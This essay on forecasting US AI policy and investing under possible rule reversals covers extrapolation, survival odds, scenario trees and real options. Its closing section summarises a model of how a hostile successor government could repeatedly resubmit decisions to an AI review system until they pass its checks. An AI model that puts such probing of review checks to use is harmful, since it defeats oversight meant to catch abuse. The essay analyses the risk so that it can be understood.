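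Another problem with the objection is that control of Congress can change during a presidential term. Trump will be president until January 2029, but Democrats will control both chambers for the last two years of his term. From January 2027, a group that wants a law passed will need Democratic votes, even if it was certain in 2025 that everything important would happen before Trump left office.

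## Forecasting policy without extending a line

An AI policy group that courted only Republicans in 2025 was also making a forecast. It assumed that the people in power, and what those people wanted, would stay the same for as long as the group needed them. This is linear extrapolation, a forecast that extends the present level or direction of policy at its present rate:

policy in t years = policy today + r × t

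Here r is the yearly change in policy. A developer who expected federal AI rules to stay as light as they were in early 2025 was assuming that r was zero, and one who expected the government to keep removing rules was assuming that it was negative.

### What a straight line leaves out

Both developers assumed that r would stay constant, but the fight over state AI laws shows how quickly it can change. After the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, the industry seemed to gain ground. Trump signed his order against state laws in December, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, would stop states from adding certain duties for developers. A forecaster extending that trend would have predicted preemption. But on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline under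 which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Extending a straight line works best when policy moves in many small, unrelated steps. Errors then grow roughly with the square root of time, so a four-year forecast misses by about twice as much as a one-year forecast. But policy also moves in jumps, as the budget studies found, and one very large change can ruin a forecast over any period.

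Changes also arrive together. Lau and colleagues report that on the night Democrats won Congress, they also gained six governorships and full control of six more states. A company might operate in ten states, each with a one in five chance of tightening its AI rules next year. If the states decide independently, the chance that eight or more tighten at once is about one in 13,000. If all ten follow the same national mood, it is one in five. The average number of states that tighten is two in both cases, so a forecast of the average would miss this difference in risk.

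Linear extrapolation also assumes that the political agenda will stay the same. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes AI as an issue that affected almost nobody's vote in the previous election. By October 2026, 3% of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll called it the country's most important problem, more than chose education. Technology and AI also ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising spending. A forecaster who knew each party's position on AI in 2024 could have inferred little about how hard either would fight over it two years later.

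### Why "no change" works for months and fails over years

Over a few months, "no change" is often the best forecast. In January 2025, the forecast for *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was a 5% chance of such a law before 2026, although only four people had made forecasts. The crowd's last forecast on a similar question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, was 1%. No qualifying law passed.

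Neither success was very impressive. RAND's 1% was the final figure before the question closed, when Congress had little time left. The answer also depended on how an AI law was defined. In 2025 Congress passed a bill against publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, but RAND's organisers had explained that such a bill regulates content and not AI systems.

Forecasts of "no change" become less reliable over longer periods because small risks accumulate. If a policy has a 10% chance of ending each year, a prediction that it will still exist next month will be right about 99 times in 100. The same prediction has a 34% chance of being wrong over four years and a 57% chance over eight. A long run of correct monthly forecasts is therefore poor evidence that a policy will last until a data centre's mortgage is paid off.

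Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, has rare evidence on how accurate forecasts prove over decades. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also estimated the chance that borders would move or regions would secede.

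The table uses Brier scores to compare the specialists with a forecaster who always predicts no change. A Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: no change | Nuclear weapons: specialists | Borders: no change | Borders: specialists |
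|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Predicting no change was as accurate as nuclear weapons specialists' forecasts over five years, but its error was more than twice theirs over 25 years. On average, the specialists had given a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to those that did not.

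Specialists on borders, however, did no better than well-educated outsiders, and their errors grew faster with time than errors about nuclear weapons did. Predicting policy may be more like predicting borders than nuclear weapons. In Tetlock's earlier and larger project, experts who predicted policy changes had trouble beating a simple base rate, the frequency of similar events.

Many of the forecasters also raised their risk estimates too little for longer periods. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over five years becomes 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or above gave lower figures for the later dates than a constant rate implies. A planner who makes a sensible estimate for one year but barely raises it for ten years makes the same mistake.

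The study has obvious weaknesses, which Tetlock and colleagues admit. It included only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. The researchers also chose subjects that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that the questions were easier than those in other tournaments, that the forecasters were unusually talented, or, most likely, both.

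Better evidence is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts were often worded so loosely that nobody can now tell whether they were right. Open Philanthropy also commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

### The chance that a policy lasts eight years

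A planner can forecast policy better by combining explicit estimates of each risk than by extending a trend line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's investment pays off only if one policy lasts from January 2025 to January 2033. Each year there is a 10% chance that the government in office, of whichever party, reverses a policy it had been keeping. This 10% is the policy's hazard rate, the probability that it ends in a given period if it has survived until then. There is also a 50% chance that a new party takes the White House in January 2029, and a 70% chance that, if it does, it reverses the policy on arrival.

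The policy has to survive eight years of the first risk and one change of president:

0.9⁸ × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.43 × 0.65 ≈ 0.28

So a policy that looks safe in any single year has only a 28% chance of lasting as long as the company needs. The next table shows how that chance changes with the inputs.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Chance of a new party in 2029 | Chance that a new party reverses the policy | Chance of lasting eight years |
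|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 70% | 28% |
| 5% | 50% | 70% | 43% |
| 10% | 59% | 70% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 70% | 43% |

The 59% is the prediction market Kalshi's June 2026 estimate of the chance of a Democratic president in 2028, as quoted in Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*. Using it instead of 50% makes little difference. The 15% is closer to the rate at which presidents of the other party have revoked executive orders in the survival studies, whereas 70% suits a policy that the other party has promised to abolish.

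In the last row, the same party is certain to keep the White House until 2033, yet the policy has only a 43% chance of lasting. In this example, eight years of modest risk under supposedly friendly governments reduce the policy's chance of lasting more than the election does, although the election gets most of the attention.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the risks are independent, but they are not. A serious AI accident could make the government reverse its own policy, help the opposition win, and make the winners more likely to undo what remains. Suppose there is an even chance that the public turns strongly against AI. If it does, the risk that the government reverses its own policy would be 15% a year, the chance that a new party takes power would be 70%, and the chance that the new party then reverses the policy would be 90%. If the public stays calm, the three figures would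 be 5%, 30% and 50%.

The averages are still 10%, 50% and 70%, but the policy has a 10% chance of lasting if the public turns against AI and a 56% chance if it does not. The overall chance is 33%, slightly better than the original 28%. Someone who depends on ten such policies is worse off than that average suggests, because most of them would fail together if the public turned against AI.

A government's policy reversal can also make a change of party less likely, because a government that gives in to voters early may stay in office. Greg Abbott may have hoped for this when he halted grid approvals for data centres in Texas, but he lost anyway.

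### From one number to a scenario tree

The survival calculation treats a reversal as permanent, but a policy can come back, as safety testing did in voluntary form sixteen months after Trump cancelled Biden's order. A scenario tree can represent such a return because it splits the future at each important event and lets later probabilities depend on earlier ones.

This example uses a probability tree to forecast whether federal law will require developers to have their most advanced models tested before release. The tree starts in December 2026, when no such requirement exists, and its probabilities are again invented.

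- **Capability gains.** There is a 60% chance that AI models keep improving quickly until January 2029.
- **Incidents.** If they do, there is a 40% chance of a serious incident by then, such as an AI-run attack that cuts off electricity. If progress slows, the chance is 15%. Overall it is 30%.
- **The present Congress and president, and their successors until January 2029.** A testing law has a 60% chance of passing after a serious incident and a 20% chance without one, or 32% overall.
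- **The 2028 election.** Each party has a 50% chance of winning the presidency. If a testing law exists, the chance that it becomes voluntary by January 2033 is 10% under a Democrat and 50% under a Republican. If none exists, the chance of passing one is 50% under a Democrat and 20% under a Republican.

These branches lead to four outcomes:

| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| Testing law by January 2029, still binding in 2033 | 22% |
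| Testing law by January 2029, later loosened | 10% |
| No testing law until after January 2029 | 24% |
| No testing law by January 2033 | 44% |

Two of the paths, with a combined probability of 46%, have a binding law in place in 2033. The conditions developers would face before then vary greatly by path. On the path where rules tighten and later loosen, comparing 2026 with 2033 would show no change, even though companies had spent years complying with a binding law.

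Colorado has already loosened its AI Act in this way. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act, Broadband Breakfast notes, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center says the lighter version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A federal law could loosen under similar pressure, or because several years without an accident made it look unnecessary.

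The tree also makes it easier to update a forecast. If a serious incident happened tomorrow, the chance of a testing law by January 2029 would rise from 32% to 60%. The chance of a binding law in 2033 would rise less, from 46% to 56%, because a later government could repeal a law passed in a panic or pass one that an earlier Congress had rejected. This version of the tree assumes that an incident does not affect who wins in 2028. A more careful version would drop that assumption, but it would require inventing more numbers.

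Writing down each step can also reveal disagreements between forecasters who give the same final probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons in ten years. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. News that the regime was secure should have raised the first forecast much more than the second.

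For each branch, a forecaster can start from how often something similar has happened. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without replacing it with a federal rule, and that major preemption laws have typically had support from both parties. The best time to preempt seems to be after conflicting state laws start to multiply and before they become entrenched. The 2025 moratorium offered no federal replacement, so a forecaster using this history would have thought it unlikely to pass, whatever the president wanted. The same forecaster would give somewhat better odds to a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which comes from one member of each party and creates federal duties, although a bill that lets stricter state laws stand preempts much less.

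### How recent forecasts did

Forecasts made around the time of Trump's return mostly got the direction of policy in 2025 right. Shortly after the 2024 election, Werbach, a Wharton professor and former lawyer for the Federal Communications Commission, predicted looser rules, with "industry self-regulation" as the catchphrase. He also expected NIST's work with companies to continue after Biden's order ended. Both predictions were right, and the White House accord of September 2026 was very close to what he had described.

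Evenett, Fritz and Giardini (2025), in *Tough on the outside, soft on the inside*, separated domestic rules from trade. Three days before Trump's inauguration, they predicted that Washington would wind down its oversight of AI safety and that states would fill the gap. They thought companies and Republican leaders in Congress would then seek a federal standard together, which is roughly what happened. They also expected Trump to keep or tighten the limits on China's access to advanced AI technology. This prediction was only half right, because he kept the basic controls but approved sales of the H200 chip.

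Two articles on AI policy under the Trump administration did not predict that it would arrange to test models before release. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) suggested the government might soon wind down its AI Safety Institute, but officials renamed it and later put it in charge of reviewing models. Axios' *Five things to watch on AI policy in 2026* (2026) did not mention such testing in January, five months before the order on early access. It did ask whether David Sacks would keep his power at the White House, and he lost his post in March, but its reporters could not have known that Mythos would alarm security officials. A forecaster could have allowed for an event of that kind without knowing what it would be.

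Some predictions are too loose to earn much credit. Werbach warned of possible "erratic policy moves" but also expected "significant continuity on the ground", and almost any outcome could fit both. More precise predictions are easier to get wrong. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* counts the first half as a success within two months, though it acknowledges that the order sets up lawsuits and doesn't ban anything. For the second half to come true, a case had to reach the Supreme Court within about a year. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the administration's efforts would produce a court ruling at all.

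Prediction markets produce precise numbers, but those numbers need careful interpretation. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the probability in the market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% by March 2026. Much of that fall may only reflect the shorter time left to pass a law. If a law had been equally likely to pass in any month, the 38% would have shrunk to about 29% by mid-March without any news. The market also had only six traders at the first date and 13 at the second. At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a preemption law.

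A bettor can also be right for the wrong reason. In Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), one trader bet against the moratorium because he thought the Senate would have to override its own rules on budget bills to pass it. Cruz had rewritten the moratorium to avoid that problem, and it failed because it lacked political support. The trader won, but his reasoning would have been a bad guide to predicting the next attempt.

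The wording of a forecasting question can leave out what a planner most needs to know. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) showed a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. Trump's order of June 2026 does not seem to count, because it is voluntary. Someone could therefore have forecast "no" correctly and still been surprised when the government began asking for early access to models.

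Forecasters also underestimated the Democrats' gains in 2026. Hashim wrote the next morning that Democrats might end up with more seats than "almost anyone predicted". A planner who expected a Democratic House and a Republican Senate would have prepared for investigations, but not for a Senate that could reject Trump's nominees.

This set of forecasts is small and hand-picked, so it cannot give a success rate, but it suggests that the difficulty lies in predicting when officials who stay in office will change their minds. People did badly at this, and such changes were also the most damaging risk in the survival calculation. They did well when they predicted that Congress would not pass a law within a year, or that a new president would do what he had promised.

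### The midterms as a new straight line

Forecasters could easily replace one extrapolation with its opposite. The day after the midterms, Bracy (2026) wrote in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that the environment had swung from a brief era of deregulation towards more oversight. The investment firm Tusk Ventures had gone further in June, writing that the rules on AI were "probably the most permissive" they would ever be.

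There are good reasons to expect stricter rules than in 2025. Most voters want them, dozens of communities have restricted data centres, and Democrats now run most of the states. But Tusk Ventures's claim covered every future year, so one looser period would disprove it. Colorado had loosened its law only the month before, though even the lighter version is stricter than no AI law.

The firm's own historical comparison casts doubt on its forecast. It dates the political turn against large technology companies to 2017, when Josh Hawley, then Missouri's attorney general, opened an investigation into Google. Nine years later, as the firm says, Google is still very successful. Congress also did little in response to years of anger at social media. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), Newton argues that AI is developing faster and that more is at stake.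 The outcome could therefore be different for AI, but anger alone has not reliably predicted federal law.

The election calendar is another obstacle. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that attention will shift quickly to the 2028 presidential race and that a comprehensive law may stay out of reach without a major AI incident. Democrats also have several incompatible plans, from technical standards written by NIST to bank-style federal charters for AI companies.

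Democrats have not agreed on who should run the investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not given his view on a joint committee.

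A new trend can reverse quickly, as happened at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and got his job back eleven days later, after Trump lobbied the board on his behalf. Between those dates, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the company had lost its best advocate in Washington. The scandal has still strengthened the case for tighter controls on chips. Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may restrict exports before the new members arrive, so the president and Congress could push policy in opposite directions within weeks of each other.

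Restrictions on data centres may not keep tightening either. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned after the vote that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned new US data-centre capacity. That would be a severe disruption, but short-term moratoriums expire, and a governor can replace them with conditions that builders can meet. Analysts cited in Revell's *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) still expected companies to spend heavily on AI in 2027. Companies can also build abroad. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*.

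A forecast made in December 2026 should therefore give stricter rules a higher probability than one made in October, especially in the states, but it should still allow for other outcomes. In June, Kalshi put the chance of a Democratic president being elected in 2028 at 59%. That figure may well have risen since the midterms, but it implied a 41% chance that Democrats would not hold the White House from January 2029, when the next administration would have to enforce whatever Congress had passed.

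## Deciding and making commitments when rules may reverse

A company may not know whether AI rules will tighten or loosen after 2028, but it still has to decide whether to start a data centre this year. It can often wait until it knows more, instead of building now or giving up on the project. Economists treat the ability to delay or alter an investment as something of value, which they call a real option. The name comes from financial options, which let their owner buy or sell an asset later without obliging them to.

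### What waiting is worth

Suppose a project costs 100. It will be worth 180 if today's policy holds, which has a 60% chance, and 40 if the policy reverses. A company that invests now gains 80 if the policy holds and loses 60 if it does not, so on average it gains 24:

0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 60 = 24

The project makes money on average, so it looks worth building. But suppose the company will find out in a year whether the policy has held. If it waits, it can build only after good news and avoid the risk of losing 60. Money next year is worth less than money today, so at a discount rate of 10% the company divides next year's gain by 1.1:

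0.6 × 80 / 1.1 ≈ 44

Waiting is worth 20 more than investing now, even though the company earns nothing for a year. With these payoffs, building now is profitable on average if the policy has more than a 43% chance of holding, but it is better than waiting only if that chance is at least 89%. Between those figures, a sensible company can support the policy and expect to profit from it, but still delay building.

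The company gains by waiting here because it could not get its money back after a reversal. If it could sell the project for 89 instead of 40, it would gain nothing by waiting. An owner can move or resell servers, but a half-finished building is worth much less if nobody is allowed to run a data centre there.

For waiting to make sense, the company must also learn something during the year. If it would know no more in a year than it does today, waiting is worth only 24 / 1.1, or about 22, and it should build now. An election usually gives only a partial answer, because the winners can still change their minds. Suppose there is a 60% chance of an election result that raises the policy's chance of holding to 80%, and a 40% chance of one that lowers it to 30%. The company would build after the good result and not after the bad one, and waiting would be worth about 28, only slightly more than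 building now.

A company that waits may lose customers to a rival or lose its place in the queue for a grid connection. If a year's delay cuts the good outcome by one-fifth, from 180 to 144, the benefit of waiting disappears, and with any larger cut, investing now is better. This is why companies that believe they are in a race may go ahead even when they expect the rules to change.

Uncertainty can even encourage investment. *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty* (Akey, Julio and Liu, 2023) lists theories in which it does, including some about projects that take a long time to finish or that open up further opportunities. A data centre that takes three years to build is an example of both. A company that starts early will be ready if policy turns out well, and may be able to stop partway if it does not.

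### How firms respond to uncertain policy

The best evidence about reversals comes from the American electricity industry. Many states have a renewable portfolio standard, which requires utilities to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. The economist Kira Fabrizio tested whether developers built less in states that seemed likely to change such rules. She could not observe developers' expectations, so she looked at whether a state had already reversed a different energy policy, the restructuring of its electricity industry. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed restructuring laws, and eight later repealed them.

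Fabrizio found in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (2013) that firms invested less in new renewable plants in the states with a repeal. The figures below, from her earlier presentation of the research, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), are the average megawatts of new renewable capacity per state each year, for states that adopted a standard.

| | Before the standard | After the standard | Increase |
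|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier repeal | 28 | 204 | 176 |
| Earlier repeal | 45 | 108 | 63 |

These are raw averages. After controlling for electricity prices, economic growth and other differences, Fabrizio found no significant effect of the standards in states with a repeal, she told The Daily Free Press (*BU prof. finds hidden costs in clean resources*).

Fabrizio's results offer some evidence that the states with a repeal were not simply bad places to build. Developers there responded much less than developers elsewhere to unmet demand created by the state's own standard, but no less to unmet demand in the wider region. This fits the idea that they distrusted the state's policy in particular.

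However, the sample included only 26 yearly observations of states that had both a repeal and a standard in force. Deschenes and Malloy later found that these standards raise wind capacity by 44% on average, and that most of the increase comes five years or more after a state adopts one. Fabrizio's data ended in 2010, so some of the states that seemed not to respond may have responded later.

Elections offer a broader test because their dates are often fixed years ahead, whatever the economy is doing. *Political uncertainty and corporate investment cycles* (Julio and Yook, 2012) found that companies invested 4.8% less on average in years with a national election. *Political Uncertainty and Investment* (Calabria, 2011) reports that the study covered 48 countries from 1980 to 2005, and that the fall was larger when the incumbent seemed friendly to markets. Companies that like the present government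 have more to lose from an election, so they have more reason to wait for the result.

When policy is uncertain, investment that firms cannot easily reverse should fall the most. *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital* (Julio and Yook, 2013) tested this with American investment abroad around 184 national elections between 1994 and 2010. Direct investment, such as putting money into a foreign subsidiary, was about 12% lower just before an election than at other times. Purchases of foreign shares and bonds, which investors can sell quickly, did not change. If investors had been worried only about a country's economy, both kinds should have fallen.

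American elections for governor have a similar effect. Jens, in *Political Uncertainty and Investment*, found that companies invested 5% less before these elections, and up to 15% less if they were especially exposed to politics. How far investment recovered afterwards depended on whether the incumbent won. According to Freeman Magazine, the 8,200 firms in her sample, which ran from 1984 to 2008, delayed nearly $108 billion of investment in total.

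A fall of 5% is far smaller than the one in the invented example, where the company stops investing altogether. Most companies' investment has little to do with who wins an election, since much of it replaces worn-out equipment or serves existing customers. The average fall could therefore be only 5% even if a few projects that depend heavily on policy face long delays. Data centres may be among those projects, but none of these studies covers AI.

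The most widely used measure of policy uncertainty is harder to interpret. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) presents an index based on the number of articles in ten American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House". The index rose sharply between 2005–06 and 2011–12. In the paper's statistical model, a rise of that size is followed by falls of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment.

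They warn that these results are "not necessarily causal". Journalists write more about uncertain policy when the economy is doing badly, which is also when companies invest less. Akey and colleagues split each of several such indices into a part that recent economic conditions could explain and a part that they could not. Only the part linked to the economy was associated with lower investment. The 6% therefore can't be read as the effect of unpredictable government. But this doesn't prove that policy uncertainty is harmless, since a weak economy may itself create real uncertainty about policy.

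Baker and colleagues have better evidence from individual companies. When policy uncertainty rose, firms that depended more on government purchases cut investment more than other firms did. A general recession cannot easily explain that difference, though expected cuts in government spending might. The election studies are still stronger evidence, because election dates do not usually depend on whether there is a recession.

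### Hedges and what they cost

A company that cannot wait can still limit the cost of a reversal by designing its products to meet the strictest rule it thinks likely. Suppose adding testing and record-keeping to a new AI product later would cost four times as much as building them in now. Ignoring interest, building them in now is cheaper on average if the chance of the rule is above 25%. If the rule never takes effect, or a legislature softens it as Colorado's did, the company will have spent money that competitors who waited did not.

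Sometimes a company can't simply meet the strictest rule, because the requirements conflict. A state might require a company to correct its model's answers to prevent discrimination, while a federal agency refuses to buy the model because it regards those corrections as political bias. Compliance also doesn't protect against a moratorium, which stops even careful builders.

Builders can spread their sites across jurisdictions. Suppose a company plans one large data centre in a state with a 20% chance of a moratorium. If it builds two half-sized ones in different states, each with the same risk, the chance of losing everything falls to 4%, provided the states decide independently. The chance of losing at least one site rises to 36%, and the average loss is unchanged. Splitting the project means paying for two sets of permits and power connections, which makes sense if losing everything would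 bankrupt the company.

This protection disappears if both states follow the same national mood. A builder is therefore better protected in states where different things would cause a reversal, such as one with plentiful power but hostile politics and another with scarce power but friendly politics. No choice of American state protects a company against a change in federal law. Holburn (2012) developed a framework for comparing regulatory risk between jurisdictions because renewable energy firms had almost no guidance for doing so, and cautioned that investors may assume developed countries are low-risk.

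Staged spending suits projects where delay is costly. In the earlier example, suppose that simply waiting a year would cut the good outcome from 180 to 130, because a rival would take the grid connection. Waiting would then be worth only about 16. But suppose the company could keep the 180 by spending 10 of the 100 now on land, permits and a deposit for the connection, and the other 90 next year if the policy holds:

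−10 + 0.6 × (180 − 90) / 1.1 ≈ 39

This is much better than building everything now (24) or waiting (16). With these numbers, the company could spend up to 43 in the first stage and still do better than by building everything now. It loses the first payment if the policy reverses, and it may pay contractors more to work in stages. A project that is still only planned may also get less protection in court, as the offshore wind cases suggest.

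Contracts can move the risk to someone else. A change-in-law clause sets out who pays, or who may leave the deal, if new rules make it more expensive or illegal. For example, a data-centre owner might agree with its main customer that rent continues during a moratorium, though the customer will want a lower rent in return. In the original example, there is a 40% chance of losing 60, so a contract that covered the whole loss would be worth 24 on average. A company might sensibly pay more if the loss would ruin it, but it should then compare the contract with waiting.

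A government can also take on the risk. *Comparing Feed-In Tariffs and Renewable Obligation Certificates* (Mennel, Romano and Scatasta, 2013) contrasts two ways of supporting wind power. Germany guaranteed owners a fixed price for their electricity over the life of the investment. Britain made electricity suppliers meet a quota, which left owners exposed to changing market prices. The fixed price protects owners but leaves electricity customers or taxpayers to cover the difference if market prices fall.

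Governments can also break formal guarantees. Spain guaranteed generous prices to solar farms in 2007, cut them from 2010 and replaced the scheme in 2013. Foreign investors brought dozens of arbitration claims and won many of them, but Spain has resisted paying. American companies with a contract may do better. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them by contract. Supportive speeches from officials would not have given the banks that claim.

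Winning support in both parties costs less than building a spare data centre but takes longer. It requires years of meetings, and a company may have to accept rules that its preferred party would not have imposed. The company may also find that neither party considers it a real friend. The technology firms that courted Democrats just before the 2026 midterms probably started too late. A company can also win local support that does not depend on party, for instance by paying for its own power lines so that its neighbours' bills don't rise.

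Firms can keep more money in reserve. An early version of Julio and Yook's election study found that firms held 5.4% more cash in the year before a vote. Cash is useful whatever the government does, but it earns little.

### How policymakers try to make a policy last

If investors doubt that a policy will last, governments have to offer them more to get the same response. Julio and Yook report that the economist Dani Rodrik calculated that, under reasonable assumptions, offsetting even a 10% chance of reversal would take an investment subsidy of 7.5 percentage points.

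Passing a statute is the obvious first step, because a later president cannot cancel it alone. If a bipartisan coalition passes it, the next majority will probably include some of the members who wrote it. But a law that both parties support is usually weaker, and Congress may well amend it before long.

Legislators cannot go further and forbid their successors to repeal a statute, because American law generally treats such formal entrenchment as invalid. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, argue that politicians get much the same result by other means, which the paper calls functional entrenchment. Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it, but he created no legal obstacle to repeal.

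A coalition that wants strict climate rules but expects to lose power could try to make the rules harder to reverse. It could create tradeable emissions permits, so that companies holding them would lose a valuable asset if Congress repealed the scheme. It could drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less influence on American politics. Or it could hand decisions to a sympathetic agency. An AI law that required outside audits might work like the permits, because the audit firms would want to keep the business. But those firms might also defend a type of audit long after it had stopped being useful.

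Giving power to an independent federal body protects a policy less than it did before *Trump v. Slaughter*, but states can still create bodies that a president cannot control.

Fabrizio suggests that governments could make their promises more credible by investing in things that are useful mainly under the policy, such as transmission lines for renewable power. Physical assets like these are harder to remove than officials. Texas had about $7 billion of lines built from its windy west to its cities, the last of which opened around the start of 2014, and wind farms could keep using them even when some state politicians turned against wind power. Fabrizio also suggests making repeal procedurally harder, or having the government build the renewable plants itself. A government worried about AI could likewise pay for testing laboratories and train people to run them, although a new administration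 could still give those people different work, as happened at the US AI Safety Institute.

Legislators also have to decide whether a law should stay in force by default when it comes up for review. A review clause requires officials to report on how the law is working but leaves it in force. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress put a ten-year limit on its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons and did not renew the ban, so it ended in 2004 without a vote to repeal it. Supporters of a policy should normally prefer a review clause, while people unsure whether it will work may reasonably want a sunset clause.

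Entrenching policy is open to a democratic objection, because voters who elect a new government expect it to be able to change policy. Some methods of entrenchment also work by weakening opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislators restricted the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, but exempted the ones that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between this sort of entrenchment and ordinary politics. Still, a programme seems easier to defend if it survives because millions of people value it rather than because its opponents can no longer organise.

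### Lasting rules and changing technology

Durable rules have a drawback when the technology changes fast. A statute that fixes a threshold at 10²⁶ operations would be hard for a hostile president to remove, but equally hard for a friendly one to update. As the technology changed, the law could miss dangerous models that needed less computing power, or cover ordinary ones that posed little risk.

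A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a rule is worth 100 to the public in its first year. Officials can revise a flexible version each year, so it stays worth 100, but there is a 35% chance that a new government abolishes it after four years. Over eight years it is worth 660 on average:

4 × 100 + 0.65 × 4 × 100 = 660

Nobody can change or abolish the fixed rule, but it becomes less useful as the technology changes. If it loses 5% of its value each year, it is worth about 673 over the eight years, slightly more than the flexible rule. If it loses 15% a year, it is worth only 485. At that rate, legislators should choose the fixed rule only if they think the flexible rule has more than about a 79% chance of being abolished.

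People who expect AI to change quickly should therefore accept considerable political risk to keep the rules adjustable. The calculation may overstate how well the fixed rule does, since an outdated rule can do harm as well as lose value. But it also assumes that officials keep the flexible rule up to date, and a government that disliked the rule could weaken it without abolishing it.

Legislators can fix a duty in statute and let officials adjust the details. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can change that threshold without a new law. The duty is likely to last, but investors still have to guess whom it will cover. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by requiring notice before each change or capping how far the threshold can move in a year, but either limit would slow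 the response to an unexpected danger.

Governments have real options too. When officials know little about a technology, a rule they can easily reverse lets them act now and learn from the results. A permanent rule is more like the data centre in the earlier example, because the government commits itself before it knows the results. But a company deciding whether to spend money on compliance would prefer the permanent rule, because flexible policy moves some of the uncertainty from the government to companies.

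### What a successor can do with a compliance system

A lasting system can also serve a government its designers would have opposed. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, studies this danger with a mathematical model of governments that use AI to make administrative decisions, such as who gets a permit or which firms to investigate. The model applies only indirectly to how governments regulate AI companies.

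An AI system's answers are uncertain, so an agency needs a way to check them against the law. The agency sets thresholds, standard forms of reasoning and record-keeping, and the checks pass a proposed decision or flag it for review. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and flagged decisions the alignment surface. The checks make open law-breaking easier to spot, but officials who can submit decisions repeatedly also learn what passes.

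He gives the example of a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the leader has to persuade many officials to bend the rules, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. If a language model reviews the cases, the leader's staff can rewrite each one until it passes. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful decision that passes and stays in force, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 63%.

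The model has three stages. A government first inherits or builds safeguards against abuse. It then decides how widely to use AI and how far to standardise the checks, usually under pressure to save money. Finally a successor takes over, who may be democratic or autocratic. In the main version, the chance that an autocratic successor manages to weaken democratic controls while staying within the procedures is

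p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η × x × s))

Here x is the share of decisions that go through the system and s is how standardised the checks are. μ₀ is the vulnerability without the system, and η measures how much the system adds. Better safeguards reduce both μ₀ and η. Because x and s are multiplied, the system adds little vulnerability if it is highly standardised but used for only a few decisions, or if it is widely used but its checks are too inconsistent to learn from.

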